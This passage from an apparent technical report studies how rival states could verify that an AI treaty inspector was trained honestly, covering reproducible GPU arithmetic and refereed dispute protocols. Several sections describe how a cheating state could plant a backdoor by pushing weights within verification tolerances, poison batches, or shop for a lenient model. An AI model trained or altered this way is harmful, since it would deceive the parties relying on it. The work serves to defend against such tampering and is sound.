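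Verifiers need a reason to do their work as well. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that payments alone can't always provide one. If every trainer is honest, a verifier who reports "success" without checking gets the same payment as one who checked, and saves the cost. The same holds if cheating is merely rare. A verifier has no reason to check when

ε < c / (v₊ − v₀)

where ε is the chance that the trainer cheated, c the cost of re-running one stage, v₊ the payment for finding a cheat and v₀ the payment for reporting success. If re-running a stage costs $100 and finding a cheat pays $10,000 more than reporting success, a verifier who thinks that fewer than 1% of trainers cheat will do better by not checking. The better the scheme deters cheating, the less reason a paid verifier has to keep checking.

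A and B have a stronger incentive to check than paid verifiers do, because a tampered inspector would harm them directly. But after several clean training runs, a finance ministry could easily decide that re-running the next one is a waste of chips. A treaty could prevent this by requiring each state to publish a commitment to its own re-run result before it sees the trainer's, so a state that skipped the work would have nothing to publish.

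### When the cheat is a state

If A secretly controls the inspector's trainer, A wants different weights that contain a backdoor, and cares little how much compute it takes to get them. A defense that only makes spoofing take as much compute as training therefore doesn't protect B.

A has much less freedom than the thief because B helped write the specification. Most published attacks require the attacker to choose something that A and B have already fixed.

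| Attack | What the cheat has to choose | If A and B fixed the specification and seed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored images | Training data, once the final weights are known | Fails, because the data don't match the committed hashes |
| Tiny steps | Step size and starting weights | Fails, because the settings and the seed fix both |
| Decoy updates | Step size, and which segments the verifier checks | Fails if the verifier also picks segments at random |
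| Forged batches | Which examples go into each batch | Fails, because the seed sets the order |
| Small pushes within the tolerance | How far each segment deviates | Works unless re-runs must match exactly |
| Tampering with one segment | Which segment to falsify | Works unless the verifier picks that segment |

The change of adversary matters for forged batches. The privacy forger keeps the weights and changes the record of the training data. Here the data are already agreed, so A would have to keep the agreed record and change the weights. If A trained on a poisoned batch and logged the agreed one, the segment would pass only if both batches moved the weights to almost the same place. The poison could then have had only a very small effect, within the tolerance.

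But A could accumulate small changes by training honestly and, at the end of each segment, pushing the weights toward a backdoored model while staying just inside the tolerance. Every segment would pass, because the verifier starts each re-run from the checkpoint that A has already pushed. The tolerance in Fang and colleagues' experiments was 0.8% of the distance between two separately trained models, so about 125 pushes in the same direction would cover the whole distance. Honest training between the pushes might undo some of this, but a backdoor probably needs a much smaller change than that. Their adaptive rule would not prevent the attack either, because with α = 1 it accepts a push almost as large as the honest update.

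*OVIG* tests a similar attack. At each step the trainer computed the agreed gradient and added a small amount of another gradient that favored a chosen wrong answer, as much as the verifier's check would allow. The targets were the 100 predictions that the model got right by the narrowest margins. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of the 100 predictions in Qwen3-4B, a language model half the size of the inspector, and all 100 in two other models. With Choi and colleagues' memorization test, it still changed 86 in Qwen3-4B. The table gives the share of predictions that changed when the verifier used the distance check from proof-of-learning.

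| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The attack is also hard to notice from test scores. In a longer run it hit all ten of its targets in ResNet-152, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%.

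*OVIG* proposes a stricter comparison. The verifier computes the gradient on the same batch with the logged weights and again with the re-run weights, then compares the two gradients number by number. The differences must stay within a profile measured from honest re-runs on ten types of GPU, with a safety margin of three. Under this check, the attack changed none of the predictions at any interval length, and at most about 1% of honest intervals failed when the team reused a profile for a different dataset or setup. A and B could use this as a fallback if exact matching is too difficult, but it rests on measurements rather than a proof. The scheme also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state, which makes up most of the data in each of the inspector's checkpoints.

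Any tolerance also lets A bias the choice of inspector without falsifying a log. Rounding makes honest runs of the same specification end with different weights, so A could train the inspector 100 times on different chips or with different numbers of GPUs, test each result on records like its own, and submit the most lenient one with its genuine log. Every segment would pass because A really did run it. This is seed shopping with rounding errors in place of seeds. Nobody has reported trying it, but Feng and colleagues got wide differences in behavior just by dividing batches differently, which suggests that A could benefit. Bit-for-bit matching would remove this option, since every honest run would then end with the same weights.

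## Making training reproducible bit for bit

A and B want identical bits so that they can check the trainer without any tolerance. AI companies want them for debugging. Zhou and colleagues use bit-for-bit agreement between two runs to find faults in production training, and *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in the industry. But a company usually repeats a run on its own machines, whereas B would have to repeat A's run on B's chips, which may come from a different manufacturer.

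### One order on one type of chip

On a single type of GPU, the simplest fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order every time. For most operations, this adds little overhead. A GPU may split one long sum in a matrix multiplication among several of its processors. Large training batches usually keep the processors busy without this splitting, so Qiang and colleagues expect that turning it off slows training only slightly.

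Making the attention gradients reproducible slows training much more. Attention compares a query, a list of numbers computed for each word, with a key computed for each word it may look at. A large GPU has more than a hundred processors. Each takes a block of keys and computes its contribution to the gradient of every block of queries, and the GPU then adds up these contributions across processors. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention routine, has a fast mode in which each processor adds its share as soon as it finishes. It also has a deterministic mode in which the processors add in numerical order, so processor 5 waits for processor 4 even if processor 5 finishes first. The deterministic mode lowers the speed of the gradient computation by up to 37.9%.

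Most of the loss comes from the waiting, and DASH avoids much of it by changing what each processor works on first. With four processors and four blocks of queries, one of its schedules looks like this:

| Processor | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
| 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 |
| 3 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
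| 4 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |

No two processors work on the same block of queries at once, so they rarely have to wait for each other. Block 1 always receives contributions from processors 1, 4, 3 and 2, in that order. In a language model, each word attends only to itself and earlier words, so some blocks of keys require much more work than others. For these models, the schedule pairs the longest jobs with the shortest.

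On Nvidia H800 GPUs, DASH computed attention gradients up to 1.28 times as fast as deterministic FlashAttention-3. For whole layers of language models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 2% to 10%. In some configurations, the theoretically best schedule ran out of registers, the chip's fastest memory, and processing the query blocks in reverse order was faster. When Qiang and colleagues repeated the same gradient computation ten times, the largest difference from a reference run averaged 0.0002 to 0.0005 without the deterministic mode and was zero with it.

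In October 2026 Nvidia described bit-for-bit repeatable pretraining with Megatron Core, its library for training large models on many GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues list its reported overhead as 2%, with arithmetic in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Xin (2026) points out in *MoE Pretraining* that the guarantee holds only while the division of work among the GPUs stays the same. AMD has a deterministic mode for its own chips. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes this mode from fixing the seed, which adds little overhead but leaves the lowest-level routines able to vary.

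A training mode that is reproducible bit for bit consists largely of ordinary settings. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable experiments in reinforcement learning, describes how to remove FlashAttention-3, make the GPUs combine their results around a fixed ring, and turn off nondeterministic algorithms in Transformer Engine, Nvidia's library of routines for language models. The rival parties could write settings like these into the specification.

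Keeping results identical when the number of GPUs changes takes further work. First, every step has to use the same examples, however many GPUs share them. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that keeps the batches identical across GPU counts as long as the recipe for preparing the data stays fixed. Second, the software has to combine the gradients as if the number of GPUs had not changed. Rhyner and colleagues report that an earlier system, EasyScale, does this with less than 1% overhead for runs that divide each batch among copies of the model. When EasyScale also had to match results across different types of GPU, its overhead on image networks rose to 236%.

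### One order on every chip

Different chips can produce matching arithmetic if the software makes them all add numbers in the same order. Microsoft's RepDL library was an early attempt at this, and the company Gensyn extended the idea to language models with RepOps. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues built RepOps for *Verde* (2025), a scheme in which several parties run the same training and a referee settles any disagreement.

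Matrix multiplication shows how it works. Each entry of the result is a separate sum of products:

C[i][j] = A[i][1] × B[1][j] + A[i][2] × B[2][j] + … + A[i][K] × B[K][j]

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns gives about 16.8 million of these sums, each with 4,096 products. The order in which a chip computes the entries doesn't affect their values, so RepOps lets the GPU compute many at once. Within each entry, it always adds the products in order, from first to last. In the earlier example where an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0, every chip that adds from left to right in 32 bits would return 0.001. That is less accurate than the A100's answer, but a verifier only needs both sides to get the same number. RepOps also uses its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, because chips can approximate them differently.

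The slowdown depends on how much work can still run in parallel. RepOps took roughly 30% to 70% longer than Nvidia's own routines on matrices with more than about a thousand rows, and about 200% longer on matrices with 256 rows. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older GPU with less memory. DistilBERT, a text model with 66 million parameters, does more of its work in small operations that Gensyn had not tuned, and training it took 312% longer on the A100 and 258% longer on the T4. Full training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the size of the inspector, did not fit on the GPUs that Arun and colleagues used, so they could test only a light form of fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices and took 126% longer.

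These figures compare RepOps with ordinary training in 32-bit arithmetic. Large models generally train in 16 bits or fewer, which is much faster, so the real slowdown for A and B would probably be larger. The method is also weakest at low precision, because the same order of operations gives the same bits only if the chips round each step the same way, and different vendors' low-precision units don't. Nvidia's GPUs also contain special units for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores, which Badash and colleagues describe as at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose ones for some calculations. Software can't change the order in which a Tensor Core adds the products inside a single instruction, because that order is built into the hardware.

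Arun and colleagues tested RepOps on four Nvidia GPUs and showed in a demonstration that certain Llama models give the same results on a CPU and a GPU. Each test used one GPU at a time. They leave runs that split a model across many GPUs to future work, though the same principle should apply.

### Logging the close calls

Chips that do arithmetic in different orders can also produce matching results if the trainer computes with extra digits and rounds the differences away. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, describes a method that computes in 64 bits and rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate operation, such as a layer's matrix multiplication. Differences between chips appear in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them.

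Rounding fails to make the two machines agree when a result falls near the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. If the machines rounded to whole numbers, for example, and the trainer's GPU got 7.4998 while the verifier's got 7.5001, one would round to 7 and the other to 8. After enough steps, one such mismatch can change the whole model. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.

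If the verifier copied every rounding direction from the trainer, it would introduce new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 6.9999 and rounds up to 7. A verifier that gets 7.0001 and also rounds up will get 8, although rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 7. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its result is further than a set threshold from the number it rounds to. For the standard operations in neural networks, a threshold of slightly more than a quarter of the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers was enough. The method also adjusts the threshold to keep the log small.

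The experiments covered three types of Nvidia GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) and two models: ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. In both full training and fine-tuning, the weights matched exactly across the GPUs.

Arun and colleagues report that the GPT-2 runs took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and needed 18 megabytes of log per step. If the log grew in proportion to the number of parameters, which is only a rough guess, training the inspector would need about 1.2 gigabytes of log per step. Over 100,000 steps, the log would exceed 120 terabytes, somewhat more than saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would take.

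The main objection to the method is that nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs stay in the spare digits. The threshold has to exceed half the largest disagreement between two GPUs on any operation, and the researchers chose it from experience with common operations. A long sum of large numbers that nearly cancel could produce a bigger disagreement. The method also can't use the fast low-precision units on modern chips, because it needs more digits than the finished weights have.

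The verifier follows rounding directions logged by the trainer it is checking, so a dishonest trainer could flip some of them. The verifier can limit this by refusing a logged direction unless its own result is also near the midpoint, but the trainer could still decide genuine close calls either way. That would give it many slightly different runs that all pass, which would again let it train many inspectors and pick one. To prevent this, A and B would need a rule that settles close calls without the trainer's input.

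### Sums that come out the same in any order

As long as the total fits in the register, a chip adds integers exactly, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) uses this for the attention gradients by converting every contribution to a whole number of small units before adding them.

Take three contributions to one gradient, 0.70, 0.52 and −0.68, and a chip that keeps two significant digits. Adding the first two gives 1.22, which rounds to 1.2, and subtracting 0.68 leaves 0.52. If the chip starts with 0.70 − 0.68, it gets 0.02 and then 0.54. The integer method avoids the disagreement as follows:

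1. Find a number B that the absolute values cannot exceed when added together. Here they add up to 1.90, so B = 2 will do.
2. Choose a scale from B and the number of bits b available, using α = 2^(b − ⌈log₂ B⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With b = 6, α = 2^5 = 32, so the unit is 1/32.
3. Multiply each contribution by 32 and round. The results 22.4, 16.64 and −21.76 become 22, 17 and −22.
4. Add the integers. The total is 17 in every order.
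5. Divide by 32 to get 0.53125.

The true sum is 0.54, so the method loses a little accuracy. The error is at most the number of contributions times B divided by 2^b. That limit is 0.094 here and negligible in the real routine, where b is 30.

All the processors need the same B before they start adding. Achanta computes it from the largest entries in the matrices involved. A chip can find a maximum in any order without changing the result, so no processor has to wait for another. On an Nvidia H100, the deterministic gradient computation was up to 1.84 times as fast as the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor. It was also 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic routine. However, the method covers only attention, and it makes only the sum independent of order. The contributions being added still come from the chip's own rounded arithmetic, so another vendor's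 chip could produce different ones.

CertiSum, the system that Rhyner and colleagues built, covers a whole training step and works across vendors. It relies on its 4-bit training format, in which each block of 32 neighboring numbers shares a scale that is a power of two, and each number is the scale times 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Measured in halves of the scale, each is a whole number from -12 to 12, so the product of any two is a whole number from -144 to 144. Chips usually add these products in 32-bit floating point, which represents every whole number up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million, exactly. If all the blocks have the same scale, a chip can add more than 116,000 products without rounding. Without rounding, the sum is the same in any order and on every chip that does the arithmetic correctly.

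Trouble starts when the scales differ a lot. Measured in the smallest unit, the numbers in some blocks are then very large, and the total may pass 2^24. CertiSum needs to know when this can happen, but adding up the absolute values of all the products would take as much work as the multiplication itself. It uses a cheaper test. For each row of numbers, it records the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). For two rows a and b, the absolute values of the products can't add up to more than the smallest of

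L(a) × M(b), M(a) × L(b), and √(Q(a) × Q(b)).

For a = (3, −1, 2) and b = (2, 4, −1), these limits are 6 × 4 = 24, 3 × 7 = 21 and √(14 × 21) ≈ 17.1. The products are 6, −4 and −2, and their absolute values add up to 12, so the smallest limit, 17.1, is safe. Each row takes part in thousands of sums, but the software computes its three statistics only once. If the limit is below 2^24, CertiSum keeps the chip's fast result. Otherwise it tries two tighter tests and, if those fail, recomputes the sum exactly, in short pieces, in 64 bits or in large integers. On a collection of educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more than 24 bits. Some operations, including attention, rarely pass the test, so CertiSum computes them exactly from the start.

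To make the result independent of the number of GPUs, CertiSum also uses each number's position in the whole matrix to decide which numbers share a scale, so splitting the matrix differently doesn't regroup them. Each GPU passes on its exact partial sum, and the system rounds only once, after combining all the partial sums.

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on Nvidia's GB200, with one GPU and with four, on web text and on program code. Fingerprints of the training state matched at every step, as did the hashes of the final weights and optimizer states. With each vendor's own routines, the losses had already differed at the first step. In a second test, on AMD chips only, they changed the number of GPUs or how the work was divided every 40 steps. CertiSum's results stayed identical to those of an uninterrupted run on one GPU. An otherwise similar 4-bit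 system without exact sums diverged at the first step after the first change.

Steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with that similar system in the larger configurations, and 15.4% to 77.3% longer in the smaller ones. Training on code instead of web text made CertiSum's steps 16% to 22% slower, because more sums needed exact treatment. Even so, at the larger sizes it was up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary 16-bit training. Older methods for order-free sums used very wide registers for every addition and could take up to 16 times as long as ordinary matrix multiplication.

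The evidence is limited to 200 steps, at most four GPUs and one number format. The method should extend to other formats in which blocks of numbers share a scale, but each would need new tests and routines. With 8-bit numbers, the quick test would fail more often, so more of the work would need the slower exact routines.

### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

The methods above all change the trainer's software. Hawkeye, from Badash and colleagues, instead leaves the GPU's matrix routines as they are and has the verifier imitate the GPU's arithmetic on a CPU. The verifier needs to know which GPU the trainer used and exactly how its Tensor Cores add. Nvidia doesn't publish all the details, so Badash and colleagues worked them out by experiment.

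A Tensor Core multiplies 16 by 16 tiles of numbers. Each entry of the result is the sum of 16 products and a running total. To find the order of these additions, Hawkeye tests groups of products. It sets the products in the group to huge values that cancel, half positive and half negative, and the others to tiny values. If the chip adds up the group before combining it with anything else, the huge values cancel and the tiny ones remain. If it mixes the group with other products, rounding erases the tiny values.

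For example, suppose the chip has only four products to add, and it adds products 1 and 2, adds products 3 and 4, and then adds the two results. Setting products 1 and 2 to a million and minus a million leaves the tiny products 3 and 4 intact. Setting products 1 and 3 that way loses products 2 and 4, because each is added to a huge number first. Trying every possible group of the 16 products shows which sums are part of which others, and so gives the full order. Further tests show how many digits the chip keeps at each stage, how it rounds, when it converts intermediate values to standard form, and how it handles subnormal numbers.

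Badash and colleagues simulated three generations of Nvidia GPU (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) in three number formats, two 16-bit and one 8-bit. Their simulator matched the GPUs bit for bit on hundreds of thousands of random tiles and on multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

Hawkeye barely slows the trainer, but the verifier has to redo the trainer's GPU work on CPUs, which is far slower. That may be acceptable for a few sampled steps, but not for repeating the inspector's whole training. Hawkeye also covers only matrix multiplication. To replay a full step, the verifier would need the order in which the software sent tiles to the Tensor Cores, and the trainer would still have to use a deterministic routine for the attention gradients.

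### How the methods compare

The table shows what experiments have demonstrated for each method. The overheads have different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Same machine, repeated | Different number of GPUs | Different vendors | Precision | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic FlashAttention-3 | Yes | No | No | 16-bit | Up to 37.9% lower speed for attention gradients |
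| DASH | Yes | No | No | 16-bit | Up to 1.28 times as fast as deterministic FlashAttention-3 |
| Megatron Core | Yes | No | No | 8-bit and 4-bit | 2% |
| RepOps | Yes | Not yet | Several Nvidia GPUs; a demonstration on a CPU | 32-bit | 67% to 374% for training Llama 1B |
| Rounding logs | Yes | Not shown | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 64-bit, rounded to 32-bit | 20% to 40%, plus 18 MB of log per step for GPT-2 |
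| FoldAttention | Yes, attention only | Not shown | Not shown | 16-bit | None |
| CertiSum | Yes | Yes | AMD and Nvidia | 4-bit | 11.8% to 60.5% at larger sizes |
| Hawkeye | Yes, matrix multiplication only | Not shown | Nvidia GPUs imitated on a CPU | 16-bit and 8-bit | Practically none for the trainer; slow for the verifier |

If A and B could agree on one type of chip and one way of dividing the work, they could repeat training exactly with only Megatron Core's 2% overhead. CertiSum is the only one of these systems shown to produce matching results on two vendors' accelerators for a model of the inspector's size. It is also the only one that handled every change in the number of GPUs that its builders tried.

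### Chips that each side trusts

Re-running the training on the same model of chip would reveal random faults, because two chips seldom fail in the same way, but it would not reveal a deliberate flaw in the chip's design. Suppose A's companies make the chips and have built in a flaw that slightly alters one calculation when a particular pattern of numbers appears. If the trainer and B both use these chips, they will get the same altered weights, and B's check will pass.

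If B re-runs the training on chips that it designed and made itself, a flaw in A's chips will cause a mismatch unless B's chips have the same flaw. Each state therefore needs to trust only its own chips. This is a large advantage for rivals, who have failed for decades to agree on shared inspection hardware.

None of the experiments described here used a Chinese accelerator. CertiSum's match was between chips from AMD and Nvidia, both American companies, and the H800 in the DASH experiments is an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Testing whether an American and a Chinese accelerator agree bit for bit during training would therefore be valuable, and a small model trained for a few hundred steps would be enough.

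Exact sums seem the best basis for such a test, because the two sides would not need to agree on an order of additions or reveal how their chips work. An exact sum has only one correctly rounded value, so each state could write its own software from the same mathematical definition. A chip without fast 4-bit units could still compute the sums in integers, though much more slowly. The two sides would also have to define the remaining operations, such as exponentials and square roots, down to the last bit. Rhyner and colleagues make this a condition for CertiSum's guarantee.

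Until then, a state without matching accelerators could check a small sample of the training steps on its own CPUs, either by using Hawkeye to imitate an Nvidia GPU or by running the same fixed-order software as the trainer.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

The matches between vendors were all on dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Most leading open models are now mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert. Training then adjusts different weights, and the runs diverge.

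Xin measured this in 80 training runs of small models, mostly mixture-of-experts models with 25 million to 117 million parameters. Changing only how the work was divided among processes did not change the model's quality. But by the end of training, the model's predictions differed from the original run's by 80% as much as if the seed had changed, and 92% of the router's choices were different. Changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect. A dense model with the same number of active weights diverged less, by 12% of the difference between seeds in 32-bit arithmetic and 58% in 16-bit. Dividing the model into more, smaller experts raised the share of the router's choices that were near-ties from 2.7% with 8 experts to 23% with 64.

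Switching to a new division of the work a tenth of the way through training altered the final model substantially, while switching after 84% of the steps barely affected it. A trainer who wanted to produce several rounding variants of a mixture-of-experts inspector and pick a favorite would therefore switch early in the run.

Exact sums should remove the near-tie problem, because the router would compute identical scores on every machine, but Rhyner and colleagues tested only dense models. Many training programs also balance the load among experts, or limit how many tokens each may take, using counts from one machine at a time. Changing the number of machines then changes the rule, even with exact arithmetic. In Xin's experiments, such rules caused early differences about 400 times larger than those from rounding, though the final differences were the same. A specification for a mixture-of-experts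 model would have to define these counts over the whole batch. A dense inspector is the simpler choice for A and B, and at 8 billion parameters it is quite practical.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training examples. One program usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients, often with different routines. A verifier has to reproduce both, and one different word in an answer changes everything that follows. The number of answers a GPU generates at once can also change the result. Thinking Machines wrote routines that remove this dependence, and Rhyner and colleagues list their running time as 1.6 to 2.1 times the usual.

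In a small test with Qwen3-8B, CertiSum also kept all 32 answers the same whether the model answered the questions one at a time, in groups of four, or in groups of four while spread over four GPUs. With deterministic 16-bit arithmetic, 29 answers matched the one-at-a-time answers in groups of four, and 25 did when the model was also spread over four GPUs.

For complete reinforcement learning runs, vLLM combines deterministic generation with Megatron's deterministic mode and provides a script for a model with half a billion parameters. This is meant to make runs repeatable on the same setup. None of the experiments here reproduced a complete run across vendors.

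The verifier could take the answers from the trainer's log and re-run only the gradient steps, which would avoid generating the answers again. But then the verifier could not confirm that the model wrote those answers, and a trainer could select ones that teach the inspector to overlook breaches by the trainer's own side.

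## Training twice and settling disagreements

If A's and B's chips can produce identical bits, neither state has to sample the other's training log. Each can train the inspector itself and compare the results:

1. A and B commit to the specification and toss for the seed.
2. Each state trains the inspector in its own data center, on its own chips.
3. Each hashes its final weights. It then publishes a commitment to that hash, mixed with random digits and its own name.
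4. Once both commitments are public, both states reveal their hashes.
5. If the hashes match, the file with that hash becomes the inspector. If they differ, neither file goes into use until A and B have found out why.

### Why neither side has to trust the other

If A trains on extra documents, edits the final weights, or skips the training, and its file differs from B's by even one bit, the hashes differ and B rejects the file. If the hashes match, A's file is identical to the one B made itself, so nothing A did can have affected it. The same check protects A from B. It also covers a single poisoned step in a long run, which sampling fails to catch, because B has repeated every step.

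B still relies on its own chips and staff. If A recruited an operator in B's data center, both runs could include the same poisoned batch and the hashes would match. B could guard against this by having two separate teams each do the run.

B also relies on the agreed code. If both states run the same program and it hides a trap, both get the same bad weights. They would be safer writing separate programs from the same mathematical definitions, because a trap in one program would then cause a mismatch. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly recommends that machines that check each other come from independent suppliers and share little code. Open-1B's training code is public, but it depends on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A and B would have to obtain the RepOps source code from Gensyn or write their own version.

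The commitments in step 3 prevent either party from copying the other's hash. Küpçü and Safavi-Naini (2021), in *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation*, studied schemes that pay two contractors for the same job and compare their answers. Earlier schemes with proofs of correctness failed when a program on a public blockchain made the comparison, because one contractor could copy the other's answer. If B copied A's hash, B would mainly harm itself, because it would adopt a file it had not checked. But other countries would see two matching hashes and assume that two runs had taken place.

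*Verifiable Computation using Smart Contracts* (Nabi, 2020) adds a test for copying. Each contractor also commits to a Merkle tree of all the intermediate states of its computation. If the answers match, each must open a different state and prove that the state belongs to the tree. A contractor that did no work has no states to open. A and B could open checkpoints in this way to convince outsiders that both trained the model.

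### Finding the first differing step

When the hashes differ, B may be confident in its own result, but it cannot yet prove to anyone else that A is wrong or rule out a fault in its own chips. A third full run might settle the matter, but another method takes less computation. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) showed how a client with little computing power can give a job to several servers and get the right answer as long as one of them is honest. The main protocol works for any efficiently computable function and assumes only a sound hash function. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

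Both runs start from the same weights and end with different ones, so there must be a first step where the two trainers agree on the starting state but disagree on the result. At least one of them got that step wrong, so a referee needs to check only it.

Verde, from Arun and colleagues, adapts this to neural networks, whose states are much larger than those of ordinary programs. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model took them about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip, so hashing every step of a 160,000-step run would take about 28 days. Each trainer therefore saves a few evenly spaced checkpoints and sends their hashes to the referee, who finds the last checkpoint where they match. Both trainers then re-run the segment after it and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The process repeats until the interval is a single step.

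Suppose the inspector's training takes 160,000 steps, the trainers save 20 checkpoints in each round, and A used a poisoned batch at step 93,217.

| Round | Steps between checkpoints | Last matching checkpoint | First differing checkpoint | Steps each trainer re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 88,000 | 96,000 | None |
| 2 | 400 | 93,200 | 93,600 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 93,200 | 93,220 | 400 |
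| 4 | 1 | 93,216 | 93,217 | 20 |

Each trainer re-runs 8,420 steps, or 5.3% of the training. With N checkpoints per round, the share is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

For N = 100, the trainers would repeat about 1% of the run. For N = 2, which halves the disputed stretch each time, they would repeat up to the whole run. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of a model this size take up a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take up a few terabytes, but they count only the weights. With the optimizer state included, the inspector would need about 1.9 terabytes for 20 checkpoints and 9.6 terabytes for 100.

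Even if A lies during the search, there will always be a first step at which A's claims differ from B's, because each new list of hashes has to start from the last state that both sides accepted and end with the hash that A has already given.

The Open-1B team hashed the training state at every step, which removed the need for a search. Two trainers who both kept these hashes could compare them to find the first step where their runs differ, without re-running anything. Hashing took about six seconds a step and cut training speed on six machines by 22%, though the team expects to remove nearly all of that slowdown by hashing on the GPUs.

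### Finding the first differing operation

A training step of the inspector is still too much work for a weak referee, so Verde divides it into operations, such as a single matrix multiplication. Both trainers re-run the disputed step and record each operation in an agreed order. Each record contains the operation's type, the sources of its inputs, the destinations of its outputs, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. A checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so a trainer cannot change its records of the step after sending the hash.

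The referee compares the two lists and asks both trainers to open the first record that differs.

- If the trainers name different operations or connect them differently, the referee looks up the right one in the agreed specification.
- If the inputs differ and come from the starting checkpoint or the training data, each trainer must prove that its input belongs to the committed set. If they come from an earlier operation, the referee opens that operation's record, on which both trainers agree.
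- If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee gets the inputs from the trainers and recomputes the operation.

In the example, the first differing record covers the batch's data. A cannot prove that the poisoned documents belong to the committed dataset, so the referee can rule against A without doing any of the model's arithmetic.

Even when the referee has to recompute something, Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The largest operation in most language models splits into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory, and further rounds can divide those pieces again. A and B would therefore hardly need to agree on a referee, because each could recompute the disputed piece on a simple computer that it trusts, as could any other country. This would reveal no secrets if both sides can already see the training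 material.

### When both trainers cheat

Verde guarantees that if one trainer is honest, the referee accepts that trainer's result and can prove the others wrong. This doesn't require a majority, which matters because two rivals who disagree don't have one. If all the trainers cheat in different ways, the referee will catch all but one and accept the last one's false result. If A and B agree on the same false file, the referee will have no dispute to settle.

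This is a threat to a third country, C, if the inspector will also examine C's records, but not to B, which knows whether it was honest. A and B might both want an inspector that overlooks a kind of breach they both commit, or one that is stricter with C. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which applies the method to comparing the accuracy of two models, assumes two competitors, only one of whom can win, instead of an honest party. Rivals meet this condition when each gains from exposing the other, but not when they share an interest against C.

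C can protect itself by training the inspector too and publishing a third hash. If it can't afford this, it can share the work. Donaghy and colleagues designed Open-1B so that many auditors can each check a few steps on an ordinary computer. The computer does the work of each of the cluster's GPUs in turn and adds up their gradients in the same order as the cluster did, so it holds only a few partial sums at a time. With 1,000 auditors, each would check 160 of the inspector's 160,000 steps. Anyone can confirm a reported error by repeating the step, but C has to trust auditors who report that a step is correct, unless several independent auditors check each one.

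Adding parties creates another way to cheat, by losing a dispute on purpose. D, secretly helping A, could publish the same correct hash as B and then answer the referee's questions falsely, so that the correct file appears to fail. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), a procedure for settling disputes about blockchain computations, prevents this by having each party commit at the outset to a Merkle tree of every state in the run. Each later answer must come with a proof that it fits the tree, so D can't defend a correct claim with false answers, and any honest party can defend it instead. For the inspector, this would require a hash at every step.

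### False hashes, refusals and faulty chips

If A only wants to delay the inspector, it could publish a random string as its hash, and the two sides would then have to resolve the mismatch. The search can distinguish only some causes of a mismatch.

| What A did | What the referee finds | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Made up a hash | A has no training state that leads to it | A lost its files |
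| Refused to open its checkpoints | No answer before the deadline | Network or storage failure |
| Trained on text outside the agreed data | A document that A cannot trace to the commitment | Hardly any |
| Used the wrong batch of agreed data | Inputs that don't match the agreed order | A bug in the data loader |
| Altered the result of an operation | One wrong output | A faulty chip or a software bug |

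If a chip was at fault, A can repeat the operation on other chips, get B's answer and accept it. A cheat who altered the result could do the same, so the repeat doesn't show whether the error was deliberate.

Intent matters less here than with sampling, where only a severe penalty makes up for the low chance of detection. With two full runs, B never adopts a tampered file, so A can gain only delay by tampering. The states can therefore treat a first mismatch as an accident and reserve penalties for slowness and repeated failures.

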